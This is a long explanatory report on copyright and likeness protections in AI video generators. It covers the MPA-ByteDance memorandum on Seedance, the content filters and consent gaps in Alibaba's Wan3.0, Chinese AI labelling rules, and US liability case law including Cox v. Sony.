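ByteDance had planned to open Seedance 2.0's API to developers on 24 February. The Decoder reported rumours that the copyright complaints were delaying the launch, possibly so that the company could add stronger filters. On the planned date, The Verge's *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video’s next big hope* reported that ByteDance had not yet released a version with working blocks.

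The dispute did not keep Seedance out of the United States for long. *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads*, a July Los Angeles Times story carried by the Miami Herald, reported that the tool launched there in the spring at an event in Santa Monica. ByteDance held a party at the Cannes film festival, signed independent filmmakers and gave some of them free monthly credits. It charged about $9 for a minute of video with sound, less than half the price of Google's Veo.

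Joel Kuwahara, who produced animation for early seasons of *The Simpsons*, said many studios had not approved Seedance but were quietly allowing people to use it. Amit Jain, the chief executive of Luma, an American competitor, thought intellectual property and geopolitical risks would keep the big studios from using it for finished films. Jason Zada, a director making a horror film with Seedance, said ByteDance had been quoting some major studios $2 million for unrestricted access.

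## What did ByteDance and the film studios agree in August 2026, and did the filters change?

On 17 August 2026 the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on protecting intellectual property in ByteDance's AI video and image generators, but did not publish its text. Seedance's filters had already changed. ByteDance had been adding restrictions since February, and by 12 August the trade publication Deadline had reported a study in which the new Seedance 2.5 blocked requests for Hollywood material.

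### The announcement

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together. Depending on the wording, some are enforceable contracts, but many are not. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the account closest to the MPA's press release, describes this one as "a shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on models like Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. It applies to the models as offered on TikTok, the joint venture for TikTok's US business, the video editor CapCut and the AI platform Dreamina, "among others". That phrase leaves it unclear whether the framework also covers ByteDance's Chinese assistant Doubao, or outside companies that buy access to Seedance and build their own services on it.

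The word "maintain" suggests that the main protections already existed. The two sides began talking shortly after the MPA's February letter, which concerned Seedance 2.0 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. In their announcement, they said the newer Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro had further improved protection. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) also reported that the protections were in those two models, which came out before the agreement. Headlines such as Chen's (2026) *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* could easily give a different impression. Neither side has identified a filter that ByteDance added because of the memorandum.

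Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, said that several months of "constructive engagement" had produced meaningful guardrails, and that the two sides would keep working to strengthen them. This was a large change in tone from February, when he said that Seedance lacked meaningful safeguards. John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, said that responsible innovation and meaningful protection for rights holders go together, and called the memorandum a framework for further collaboration as the technology develops. DoNews' *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成合作，共同保护生成模型知识产权* carried a statement from ByteDance that the two sides would protect creative content worldwide.

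None of these statements describes a specific measure, such as a prompt filter, a check on uploads or a takedown procedure. Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, noted that details "were not readily shared". In February the MPA had told ByteDance that general statements were no longer enough. ByteDance may since have given the MPA specifics in private, but the public statements are still general.

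### Enforcement, money and training

The public statements do not explain who checks the filters, how often, or what happens if they fail. If Seedance produced a recognisable Darth Vader, for example, nobody outside the two organisations could tell whether ByteDance had broken the agreement or how quickly it would have to fix the problem. *美国电影协会与字节跳动达成谅解备忘录* (钟, 2026) listed monitoring, dispute resolution and the scope of any licensing among the details still to be settled.

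The studios apparently receive no money. AskFuzz, a site with machine-written news summaries, cites the Los Angeles Times as reporting that this was the MPA's first agreement with an AI company, and describes it as a truce without payments for the studios' catalogues. A machine-written summary is a weak source, but the lack of payments is consistent with the official statements, in which neither side mentioned payment or a licence.

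A licence would also have affected users very differently. Disney's deal with OpenAI was meant to let people generate its characters, whereas guardrails are meant to prevent this. Some reports blur the difference. Knapp wrote that the framework covers how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties", and 钟 expected a clearer path to authorised use. Rivkin and Rogovin announced no such permission.

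They also did not mention past training, although the MPA had wanted ByteDance to delete the studios' works from Seedance's training data. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Sony's AI research division, says that guardrails do not undo training on protected content or replace licensing. The studios' complaint about training therefore still stands unless they gave it up in the agreement's unpublished text. That text may include a promise not to sue, but the individual studios own the copyrights, and the MPA's signature would not necessarily bind each of them.

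### Does the agreement cover actors?

The published statements concern intellectual property and do not mention likeness, faces or voices. In February, ByteDance had promised to prevent unauthorised use of "intellectual property and likeness". It is unclear whether the published statements cover likeness, because people use "intellectual property" in different ways. Hoag and colleagues count celebrity likeness as a category of intellectual property, but Rivkin spoke of copyright, which does not protect an actor's face.

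IIPLA News' *Motion Picture Association and ByteDance Forge AI Agreement to Safeguard Hollywood IP* (2026) reported that ByteDance had also adapted the technology to better protect "likeness rights". The filters may do this, but nothing public shows that the agreement requires it. If ByteDance kept blocking Spider-Man but stopped blocking Tom Cruise, the MPA would have no obvious complaint under the announced terms, and Cruise could not enforce an agreement he did not sign.

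The announcement does not list SAG-AFTRA as a party, and general searches found no comment on it from the union, Cruise or Pitt. Performers were more directly involved in the late-2025 dispute over OpenAI's video generator. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* reported that unions, studios and talent agencies pressed for changes together in that dispute. The union may have taken part in the ByteDance talks without saying so, or it may have had nothing to add to its February statement.

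### Six months of new restrictions

ByteDance suspended uploads of real people's images in February, then postponed the global release of Seedance 2.0, which it had planned for mid-March. The Decoder, citing the technology publication The Information, reported that ByteDance's lawyers were working through the legal problems while its engineers built safeguards. Paying users in China complained that the new filters blocked harmless prompts.

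By 31 March ByteDance had begun a cautious release of Seedance 2.0 abroad, with watermarks and filters for protected material, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026). The Next Web did not consider these protections impenetrable. A watermark helps people identify a video as AI-generated but does not stop anyone from making it.

In CapCut, ByteDance also blocked input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. A service can block all real faces by detecting that a photograph shows a person, without identifying them. This gives private individuals the same protection as stars, but it also stops users from uploading their own faces. Blocking characters is a different task because the service has to recognise each one, and somebody has to decide which ones to block.

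Seedance 2.5 gave users more ways to supply protected material. ByteDance Seed's launch post of 31 July, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), advertised clips of up to 30 seconds and requests with up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound recordings. A filter therefore has up to 50 files to check per request, as well as the prompt. The post's three main highlights were references, editing and longer clips.

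Another option is to check the finished video. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*. They trained a neural network to convert images into lists of numbers, with similar lists for different images of the same character. They stored the lists for 250 reference images of 50 copyrighted characters and other subjects. For each new video, their program averaged the lists for all the frames, found the closest stored image, and flagged the video if the similarity was at least 0.77 (the maximum is 1).

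The program flagged 138 of 139 videos made from the copyrighted images and cleared all 112 others, for an accuracy of 99.6%. The real task would be much harder. Chowdhury and Tonmoy made the copyrighted videos from the same images that were in their database, and made the harmless ones with a different video generator, so the program may partly have learned to tell the two generators apart. Still, the experiment shows one practical use for an agreement with studios, which could provide the reference pictures a developer needs to screen finished videos. It is not publicly known whether the MPA's members supply ByteDance with any.

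### The Seedance 2.5 study

WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* reproduces the opening sentence of a Deadline report, which said research had found Seedance 2.5 to be "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* ("Seedance 2.5 has begun to block deepfakes of Cruise and Pitt"), on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, summarises the same finding. So the filters seem to cover at least some actors' faces, even though the public terms of the August agreement do not.

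The original study is hard to trace. Neither WorldPing's brief nor PlayGround.ru's summary identifies the researchers, the number or kind of requests, the share that Seedance refused, or the refusal rate for version 2.0. "Successfully blocking" could therefore mean that every request failed or that most did, and a test of ten requests would be much weaker evidence than a test of a thousand. It would also help to know who paid for the work, because ByteDance and the studios both had an interest in the result.

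Hoag and colleagues' report on image generators gives an example of a fuller test. They put together 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. A third of the prompts named the subject, and the rest only described it. Each prompt could end in a refusal, an image without anything recognisable, or an image that another AI model recognised as the protected subject. They then calculated the rates of refusals and recognisable copies.

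A test should measure both how often a service refuses requests and how often it produces recognisable copies. Suppose one service refuses 70 of 100 requests and produces a recognisable copy in 10 cases, while a second refuses only 40 but produces 5 copies. The second protects the characters better, even though its filter is less strict. The test should also include harmless requests, since a service that refused everything would score perfectly on both measures but be useless. Complaints from Seedance's paying users in China suggest that excessive refusal is a real problem.

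In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen image generators, eleven closed and three open. All the closed models refused some requests, at widely varying rates, but all fourteen models still produced recognisable protected material. The test did not include Seedance because it covered only image generators. Sony also owns one of the studios that wrote to ByteDance, so it has an interest in stricter filters, although Hoag and colleagues describe their method in detail. Their results cast doubt on any claim that a service blocks all protected material, but Seedance 2.5 came out four months later and may well be better than the models they tested.

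Any comparison with Seedance 2.0 also depends on when that version was tested, because ByteDance changed its filters during the spring. Version 2.0 might already have been refusing many requests by July, in which case the improvement would have little to do with the new model. ByteDance can change its filters at any time, so even a thorough test from August would need repeating to show how Seedance behaves in December.

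### Would the same terms work for other companies?

ByteDance's example suggests that a developer can restrict protected material and still offer the features customers want. Seedance 2.5 makes clips as long as Wan3.0's and accepts more than twice as many reference files. If the study's finding is right, a competitor would struggle to argue that long clips and flexible references make such filters impossible.

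The agreement creates no duties for Alibaba, because Alibaba did not sign it. An agreement between two parties generally can't bind a third, and the MPA is a trade body without the power to make rules for AI companies. Rights holders outside the MPA, such as Japanese anime studios and independent filmmakers, also have no published role in the agreement. ByteDance's own obligations are uncertain because the text is secret.

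ByteDance also had particular reasons to cooperate. The MPA and several studios had threatened legal action, it was trying to win over filmmakers in the United States, and its apps have many American users. A company that has received no public complaint has less reason to negotiate, though it might prefer to agree on terms before a dispute.

钟 called the agreement a reference for other AI companies, and IIPLA News suggested that it could serve as a model. Neither reported that another developer was negotiating. General searches up to early December 2026 found no call from the Motion Picture Association (MPA) or any news outlet for Alibaba or other companies to sign similar terms. The MPA's list of its statements, *Defending Creators*, includes responses to OpenAI in October 2025 and ByteDance in February 2026, each after a new video model had caused trouble.

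Alibaba launched Wan3.0 one week after the MPA and ByteDance announced their agreement. The model had already been in public testing for eleven days at the time of the announcement, so Alibaba had little time to respond to the terms before launch.

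## What can Wan3.0 do with a real face or a film character, and how does Alibaba restrict it?

Wan3.0 can put a person from an uploaded photograph into a new scene, give that person a voice from a recording, and change the words someone speaks in existing footage. Alibaba's developer documents describe automatic filters, including one that can reject prompts and uploads for suspected intellectual property infringement. The two documents specific to Wan3.0 describe no check on whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use.

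### How reference-to-video works

Developers use Wan3.0 by sending requests from their own software through its API. A reference-to-video request contains a written prompt and some files, within the limits in Alibaba Cloud's guide.

| Type of file | Maximum number | Other limits | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 10 | 20 MB each | A person, object, setting or style |
| Video clips | 5 | 15 seconds in total, 100 MB each | A person, movement or camera work |
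| Sound recordings | 5 | 15 seconds in total, 15 MB each | A voice or music |
| Document or web page | 1 | Web pages must be public | Subject matter for the video |

The service numbers each type of file separately, and the user gives each file a role by citing its number in the prompt. One sample request in Alibaba Cloud's *万相3.0-视频生成API参考*, the API reference for Wan3.0, combines a video of one person with a picture of another and three more pictures for the props and setting. The first person sits in a chair, plays a gentle folk tune and remarks on the sunshine. The second walks past, puts something on the table and asks to hear the song again. Wan3.0 can generate such a scene even if the two people have never met or said those lines.

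Wan3.0 is designed to keep people and objects looking the same while the user changes where they are, what they do and what they say. The service takes one to five minutes to return a video file.

Users can also upload a photograph for Wan3.0 to animate, and it becomes the first frame of the video. If the upload is a press photograph of an actor, the photographer would have a much clearer copyright complaint than if Wan3.0 had used only the actor's face, because the photograph itself appears in the video. Users can't add a separate voice recording in this mode, but they can still write dialogue.

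Third, users can edit a clip they upload. In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, the user tells Wan3.0 to change a man's line to "The deal is done. Now... we disappear." Wan3.0 can also change a character's age, clothes or whole appearance, or generate what happened before and after the clip. The input and output together can last at most 30 seconds, so a user can edit a scene at its original length only if it is 15 seconds or shorter. If the scene came from a film, the edited clip would contain much of the original footage, so the studio would not need to argue that a new character resembles its own.

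### From Wan2.6 to Wan3.0

In December 2025, Alibaba promoted Wan2.6's reference-to-video feature as a way for users to appear in AI videos with their own face and voice. The feature works just as well with another person's face and voice. By March 2026, Alibaba Cloud offered scenes with up to five characters who kept their appearance from shot to shot.

Wan2.7 added editing by written instruction. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan video editing API reference*, users could combine text, images and video in an editing request. Wan3.0 also accepts a voice recording without any video, which makes it easier to imitate someone who has appeared on a podcast but never on film. One photograph and a few seconds of speech can be enough.

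Alibaba now recommends Wan3.0 to customers who want to replace Seedance 2.0, the model behind the Cruise clips. Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing* lists Wan3.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse as equivalents to Seedance 2.0 and Runway's Gen-4 for reference-to-video. The list compares features, and models with the same features can have very different filters.

### What a reviewer was able to request

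In a beta review by 爱范儿, Wan3.0 carried out a first-day request for an anime short with the camera language of two named Japanese films and a television series. Any filter in place therefore did not reject a prompt merely for naming protected works.

The request concerned only camera work, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a user asked for the heroine of *Suzume* herself. Without uploading a picture, the reviewer also asked the model to imitate the look of a popular series of AI videos of Chinese heavenly palaces, and was fairly pleased with the result. That request didn't involve a particular character either.

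To test faces, the reviewer uploaded a picture of a man with sharp features, short black hair and a long black police coat as the first frame. In the scene, the man has just learned that his pregnant wife is dead, and he must show disbelief, grief and rage through his face and body alone before he fires a gun. The reviewer told Wan3.0 to keep his face and clothes unchanged, and found that it largely did.

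The reviewer does not identify the man, who may well be fictional. The test is decent evidence that Wan3.0 can preserve a face through strong emotion, which would make an imitation of an actor more convincing. It does not show whether the service would accept a photograph of Tom Cruise. The reviewer also found that repeating a prompt produces a different face each time, and suggested uploading a reference picture to keep a face the user likes.

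### Accounts and terms of use

Alibaba's restrictions are spread across documents for several products, and few of them mention Wan3.0 by name. The table lists the restrictions in the order they would apply to a request.

| Stage | Documented measure | Written for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Real-name verification | Alibaba Cloud's Model Studio platform |
| Accepting the terms | Warnings about characters, voices and logos | The Qwen app |
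| Uploading a face | Reminder to have permission | EMO, an older portrait model |
| Generating the video | Automatic checks on inputs and output | Qwen Cloud and Model Studio |
| Labelling the video | Optional visible watermark | Wan3.0 |
| After delivery | Deletion of the stored video after 24 hours | Wan3.0 |

Developers use Wan3.0 through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for AI models. Alibaba Cloud's *Error codes* lists real-name verification among the conditions for activating the platform. For customers in mainland China, this is probably because the country's rules on "deep synthesis", its legal term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, have required providers to verify users' identities since January 2023.

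Verification helps Alibaba identify who misused the model, but it doesn't stop the misuse. It also covers only Alibaba's direct customers. If a company builds a video app on Wan3.0, Alibaba verifies the company, but the person who uploads a photograph may have given the app only an email address.

Several agreements then apply at once. Alibaba Cloud's *Service Agreements* lists five for Model Studio, including a general service agreement, a notice about trial features and a separate agreement for open-source models. Under the strictest published rule, in Alibaba Cloud's service-specific terms, people may use videos from a model trial only to evaluate the model and may not give them to any third party. Posting a trial video on social media would break this rule whether or not it showed a real person or a film character.

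People who use Wan3.0 in the Qwen app also have to follow the app's usage policy, which took effect on 13 December 2025, before Wan3.0 existed. It tells users to avoid prompts that may infringe copyright, such as "Please generate an illustration of character X from company X", or other rights, such as requests for a song in a named person's voice or a T-shirt with a brand's logo. It forbids intimate images made without the consent of the person shown.

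The examples quite closely match the ways people misuse video generators. But the policy only asks users to "avoid" such prompts, and it leaves them to recognise a protected character or voice. Someone who wants a Spider-Man clip already knows the character, so a warning will mainly help users who had not thought about permission.

### Uploaded faces and consent

Each upload to the Wan3.0 API consists of a file and a code for its type, such as "reference image" or "reference audio". According to Alibaba Cloud's API reference, there is no place to name the person shown or attach a consent form. The service also accepts a link to any suitable picture on the public internet, so the user doesn't need a copy of the photograph.

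Alibaba is more explicit about permission for EMO, a model that animates a portrait to match a voice recording. A note in Alibaba Cloud's *EMO 视频生成 API参考* tells users to make sure that their images and recordings come from lawful sources and that they have permission to use them. The Wan3.0 guide and API reference have no such note, although Wan3.0 can also make a portrait talk.

The difference may reflect how Alibaba writes its documents, since a general agreement can contain the same requirement. Under the deep synthesis rules, a company that offers face or voice editing in China must remind users to inform the person concerned and obtain their separate consent, so Alibaba has a legal reason to include the reminder somewhere. Reminding users to get consent is still a much weaker safeguard than requiring proof of consent.

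Alibaba checks faces for some of its services. Alibaba Cloud's error list includes messages for photographs that are too dark, show several people or show a face turned away from the camera. These checks test whether a picture is technically usable, so a well-lit, front-facing portrait of a famous actor would pass all of them.

To check for consent, a service could ask the person in the photograph to record a short video while reading out random numbers, then compare the face in the video with the one in the photograph. That would let people use their own likeness and make it harder to use anyone else's. Alternatively, the service could compare each upload with a collection of famous faces, but this would protect only celebrities.

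Scenario, a company that resells access to video models, says in its *Content Policy & Copyright* that it checks reference pictures for ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 and rejects those that resemble a public figure. It describes no equivalent check for Wan. This could mean that Alibaba handles such pictures itself, that ByteDance demanded stricter treatment after February, or that Scenario has not added the check.

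### Filters on prompts, uploads and videos

Qwen Cloud's developer guide, *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, gives the fullest description of Alibaba's filters. Moderation runs automatically on every API request. For video, it checks the written prompt and the reference pictures and clips, then the finished video, so a request can fail before or after generation.

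If the filter blocks something, the developer receives an error code. One code covers "inappropriate content" in the input or output, and another covers input "suspected of being involved in IP infringement". The filter could therefore, in principle, stop a request for a studio's character.

The guide does not name any Wan model, but the Wan3.0 API reference refers developers to Model Studio's shared list of error codes, which includes both of these codes. The same kind of moderation probably applies to Wan3.0, although it may not use every code on the list.

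The public description leaves some important gaps:

- The infringement code applies to inputs. Qwen Cloud describes checks on finished videos for inappropriate content, but no separate infringement code for them. A prompt that seems harmless could still produce a recognisable character.
- The inputs listed for video are text, images and video clips. Wan3.0 also accepts sound recordings, documents and web pages, which may contain a person's voice or a protected text. Alibaba may have extended its filters to cover them.
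- Wan3.0 by default uses a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generation. A filter that checks only the original prompt would miss anything added in the rewrite, and the documents do not specify which version it checks.
- "IP" may or may not include an actor's likeness. Neither the guide nor the error list explains which characters or people the filter recognises, or how close a resemblance has to be.

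Some customers may face looser filters than others. Alibaba Cloud tells customers whose content triggers the "inappropriate content" code that they can apply for whitelisting through their account manager. A hospital that needs anatomical pictures, for example, would have a good reason to apply. A test from an ordinary account therefore might not show what a large, whitelisted customer can make.

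Customers can add another layer of image moderation. Alibaba Cloud's description of this service lists pornography, political content, terrorism, contraband, advertising spam, religion, special symbols and abusive text, among other categories, but not copyright or celebrity likeness. The categories cover images that are offensive or illegal in themselves, while an unauthorised video of an actor drinking coffee can look innocent.

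### Evidence about refusals

Scenario also describes Wan as having "moderate restrictions" on video generation, compared with "strict and inconsistent" for Kling V3, a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Scenario bases these ratings on what it has observed among its customers. It does not give a refusal rate or the number of requests, and its entry for Wan does not specify a version.

The rating probably reflects violence and nudity more than celebrities, because Scenario does not break it down by subject for Wan. The company also says it can't see why a provider rejected a particular prompt. I wouldn't use the rating to judge how often Wan3.0 blocks requests for famous faces.

 

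A proper test could use photographs of celebrities, photographs of consenting volunteers, and AI-generated faces of no real person. If the service refused 90 of 100 celebrity pictures and 85 of 100 volunteer pictures, it would be blocking realistic faces in general. If it refused 90 celebrity pictures but only 5 volunteer pictures, it would be recognising famous people, and private individuals would have little protection. The testers would also have to repeat the requests in different regions and date the results, since Alibaba can change the filters without releasing a new model.

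### Visible and hidden labels

Wan3.0 can add a watermark to its videos, but the option is off unless the customer turns it on. Picsart, a design company that resells the model, says the watermark reads "AI Generated" and appears in the lower right corner. Qwen Cloud's general guide also lists the watermark as off by default, but gives its text as "Generated by Qwen AI". The guide advises customers to use it when transparency or the law requires it.

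Mainland Chinese law often requires labels on AI-generated content. The internet regulator and three other agencies issued labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both a visible and a hidden label. For video, the visible label has to appear in the opening picture and in a suitable place around the player. The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the pictures and sound, and records that the content is AI-generated, the name or code of the service provider, and a reference number for the content.

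Social media platforms must also check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if a video is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the video, or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must add a more cautious notice.

As an exception, these rules let a provider supply a video without a visible label if the user asks, provided that the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and the provider keeps records for at least six months. A company that offers Wan3.0 videos to the Chinese public through its own app may also have to add the labels itself. The default setting of Wan3.0's optional watermark therefore doesn't show on its own that Alibaba is breaking the rules.

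Neither the Wan3.0 guide nor the API reference mentions a hidden label. Alibaba may add one automatically, which anyone could check by examining a new video's metadata. Either kind of label shows viewers that an actor did not perform a scene, but it does not show that the actor agreed to it.

### Complaints and takedown

Alibaba deletes each Wan3.0 video from its servers 24 hours after generation, so a customer who wants to keep it has to save a copy before then. By the time an actor or studio notices a clip, the copies will usually be on a social media platform or somebody's computer. The rights holder would have to ask the platform to remove it, because Alibaba would no longer have the file.

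A complaint could still lead Alibaba to suspend the customer's account or add the face or character to its filters. To suspend the right account, though, the company would have to match the clip to a request. Customers can look up a Wan3.0 task by its number for only 24 hours. According to Qwen Cloud, the platform generally does not keep inputs and outputs after it returns a response, but it does log times and request numbers for billing.

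If the same practice applies to Wan3.0, Alibaba might know when a customer made a 30-second video but not who appeared in it. A reference number in the hidden label could solve this problem if the label survived when people copied and reposted the video.

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of public generative AI services to offer a complaints channel. The two Wan3.0 developer documents do not describe one or explain what a studio would need to submit to have a character blocked.

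### Mainland and international services

The Wan3.0 API reference lists five locations: Beijing, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. The instructions are the same for all five, with a watermark setting but no consent field. Customers need an access key for the location they use.

In March 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation* described separate modes for processing data only in mainland China, only in the United States, anywhere outside the mainland, or worldwide. These modes determine where the computing takes place, but they do not show whether Alibaba applies the same filters in each location.

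One entry in Alibaba Cloud's error list suggests that some of the moderation happens in China. It covers cases where a user outside the mainland sends a file and the moderation system cannot download it in time. Alibaba Cloud attributes the failure to the unstable cross-border connection and recommends storing the file on the mainland. The entry does not mention Wan3.0 and may not apply to customers of the Singapore or Virginia services. Sending the same requests to Beijing and Virginia and comparing the results would be more informative than any of these documents.

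### What closed weights change

Alibaba has much more control over Wan3.0 than it had over the open Wan2.1, which hobbyists quickly adopted for pornography. 404 Media quoted a Telegram user who said somebody had already made the first Wan2.1 LoRA, for a particular sex act.

A LoRA is a small add-on that teaches a model something new, such as a style, an action or a person's face. Its name stands for "low-rank adaptation". A large model contains many tables of numbers, and retraining all of them is expensive. In a LoRA, the original table *W* stays fixed and the user trains two much smaller tables, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

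*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* has 5,000 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 5,000 columns. Together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.64% as many. Because there are so few numbers to train and store, hobbyists can adapt a model they could never afford to train from scratch, and they can easily share the resulting files. With an add-on trained only on pictures of one actor, the model can generate that actor's face even if the developer kept it out of the original training data.

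Wan3.0's weights are closed, so users cannot attach their own LoRA unless Alibaba offers that as a service. Alibaba can also close an account or update its filters for all customers at once, whereas an update to a downloaded model reaches only the users who install it.

Alibaba has kept Wan3.0 closed, but people who saved copies of Wan2.1 or Wan2.2, the last open flagship, can still use them. Those models lack many of Wan3.0's features. Still, an older model without filters may be a bigger threat than a newer, filtered one to a private individual whose photograph is online.

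Outside companies that offer Wan3.0 can add their own checks. Picsart's version of the API has a content moderation setting that is on by default. Scenario tells customers that it can review blocks from its own filters but cannot lift those imposed by the model's provider.

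## Who is liable when a generated video copies a film character?

In the six-dollar example, a user asks Wan3.0 for a scene in which a famous actor fights alongside a studio's superhero. Under US copyright law, the studio could have a claim against the user, Alibaba, or both. It could also sue Alibaba for training the model on its films. American courts have only started to apply these rules to video models, mainly in lawsuits by Hollywood studios against the American company Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax. Chinese courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou have already ruled on AI copies of the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

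### Characters and styles

US courts treat a general style much like an idea, which anyone may use. If a studio could own soft evening light and hand-painted clouds, it could stop other animators from making films that copy nothing specific from its own.

A superhero can be specific enough for copyright to protect. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 case about replicas of the Batmobile, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable whenever it appears, and be especially distinctive. The Batmobile met these conditions even though its design changes from film to film, but a generic caped hero would not.

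A work that imitates someone else's style can infringe if it also copies specific details. In 1987 a New York court ruled against Columbia Pictures over a film poster that resembled Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan. Steinberg could not own a sketchy drawing style, but the poster also had very similar buildings and much the same layout.

In the example, the studio would have to show that it owns the copyright and that the clip copies protected features of the hero. It would not have to find a matching scene or plot in one of its films. The clip could infringe as a copy, because it reproduces the hero's design, and as a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. The studio owns the rights to make both, so a new story doesn't help the user much, just as it wouldn't help someone who made an unauthorised sequel.

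The user might still claim fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. That argument is decent if they use the hero to mock the films, but poor if they just want to see another fight.

### Copying films for training

A developer has to copy films to train a model on them. If it has no licence, it will probably rely on fair use as well. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor favours the developer if the use is "transformative", which roughly means it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

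Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three US decisions on AI training in July, and they point in different directions:

- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, about a legal research tool, the court found no fair use. An appeals court heard arguments in June.
- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated books was not. The parties settled.
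- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge thought that such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors had argued their case badly.

All three cases concerned text. In *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a developing consensus among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, says the critical question is whether models help people create new expression or replace the originals by giving users access to protected expression.

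That question is harder for a video developer than for Anthropic. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that the model had given users copies of their books, but the studios say that video models generate Darth Vader on request. A model that generates a studio's character looks much more like a substitute for the studio's work. This may be one reason the studios have focused on what the models produce. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) contrasted that strategy with earlier lawsuits about training data.

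Licensing is also more practical for films than for books. According to Wallis, a lawyer at Munck Wilson, Meta planned to budget $100 million for book licences but gave up after finding no central system for buying them at scale. A video developer could license a large share of Hollywood's best-known characters from a handful of studios. Disney's agreement to let OpenAI's users generate its characters also supports the studios' argument that unlicensed clips compete with something they could sell.

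### Did the user or the developer make the copy?

A defendant is directly liable for copyright infringement only if it did the copying itself, whether or not it intended to infringe. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that when customers of the cable company Cablevision pressed "record" on a remote recorder, the customers, not the company, made the copies. Alibaba could similarly argue that the user chose the superhero and Wan3.0 merely generated what the user requested.

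The comparison with a recorder works poorly if the user typed only the hero's name. A recorder stores the programme the customer picked, but a video model has to supply the hero's costume, emblem and face, which it can do only because of how the developer trained it. The studios make a similar argument against MiniMax, saying its outputs often include costumes, accessories and backgrounds that the prompt did not specify.

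Sometimes the user doesn't choose the character. VN.ai, a startup that checks AI models for copyright infringement, tested 15 popular models, including Seedance 2.5. Each generated a protected character that the prompt had not named at least once, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian summary of an October Deadline report. VN.ai benefits commercially from such results, but they fit what Hoag and colleagues found for image generators. They also suggest that Seedance 2.5's filters are good but incomplete.

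If the user instead uploads a picture of the superhero, the Cablevision argument is much stronger, because the user supplied the protected design. Liability for the same clip could therefore depend on how the user made it.

In a 2024 ruling on artists' claims against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, Judge William Orrick wrote that the choice between a direct claim and an inducement claim "depends on how Stable Diffusion works", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). A court could find both the user and the developer liable. Studios have good reason to sue the developer, because it has more money and can change the model for everyone.

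### The Supreme Court's ruling on secondary liability

Secondary liability is responsibility for helping or inducing someone else's infringement. If a court decided that only the user made the superhero clip, the studio would have to prove secondary liability to win against Alibaba.

On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court made such claims much harder in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider, because its customers shared music illegally. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. All nine justices sided with Cox, though two disagreed with the majority's reasoning.

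Many courts had previously held a company liable if it knew about infringement and contributed to it materially. The law professor Tyler Ochoa wrote that the majority seemingly rejected this standard, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Under the new test, a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* sets out the two ways to prove this:

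- The provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, so that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

The condition about lawful uses goes back to a lawsuit over Sony's Betamax video recorder. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* recounts that Disney and Universal sued Sony for contributory infringement and lost in the Supreme Court in 1984 because people could also use the recorder lawfully. A general video model like Wan3.0 would very likely pass this test too, because people can use it to animate a poet's biography or advertise their own products.

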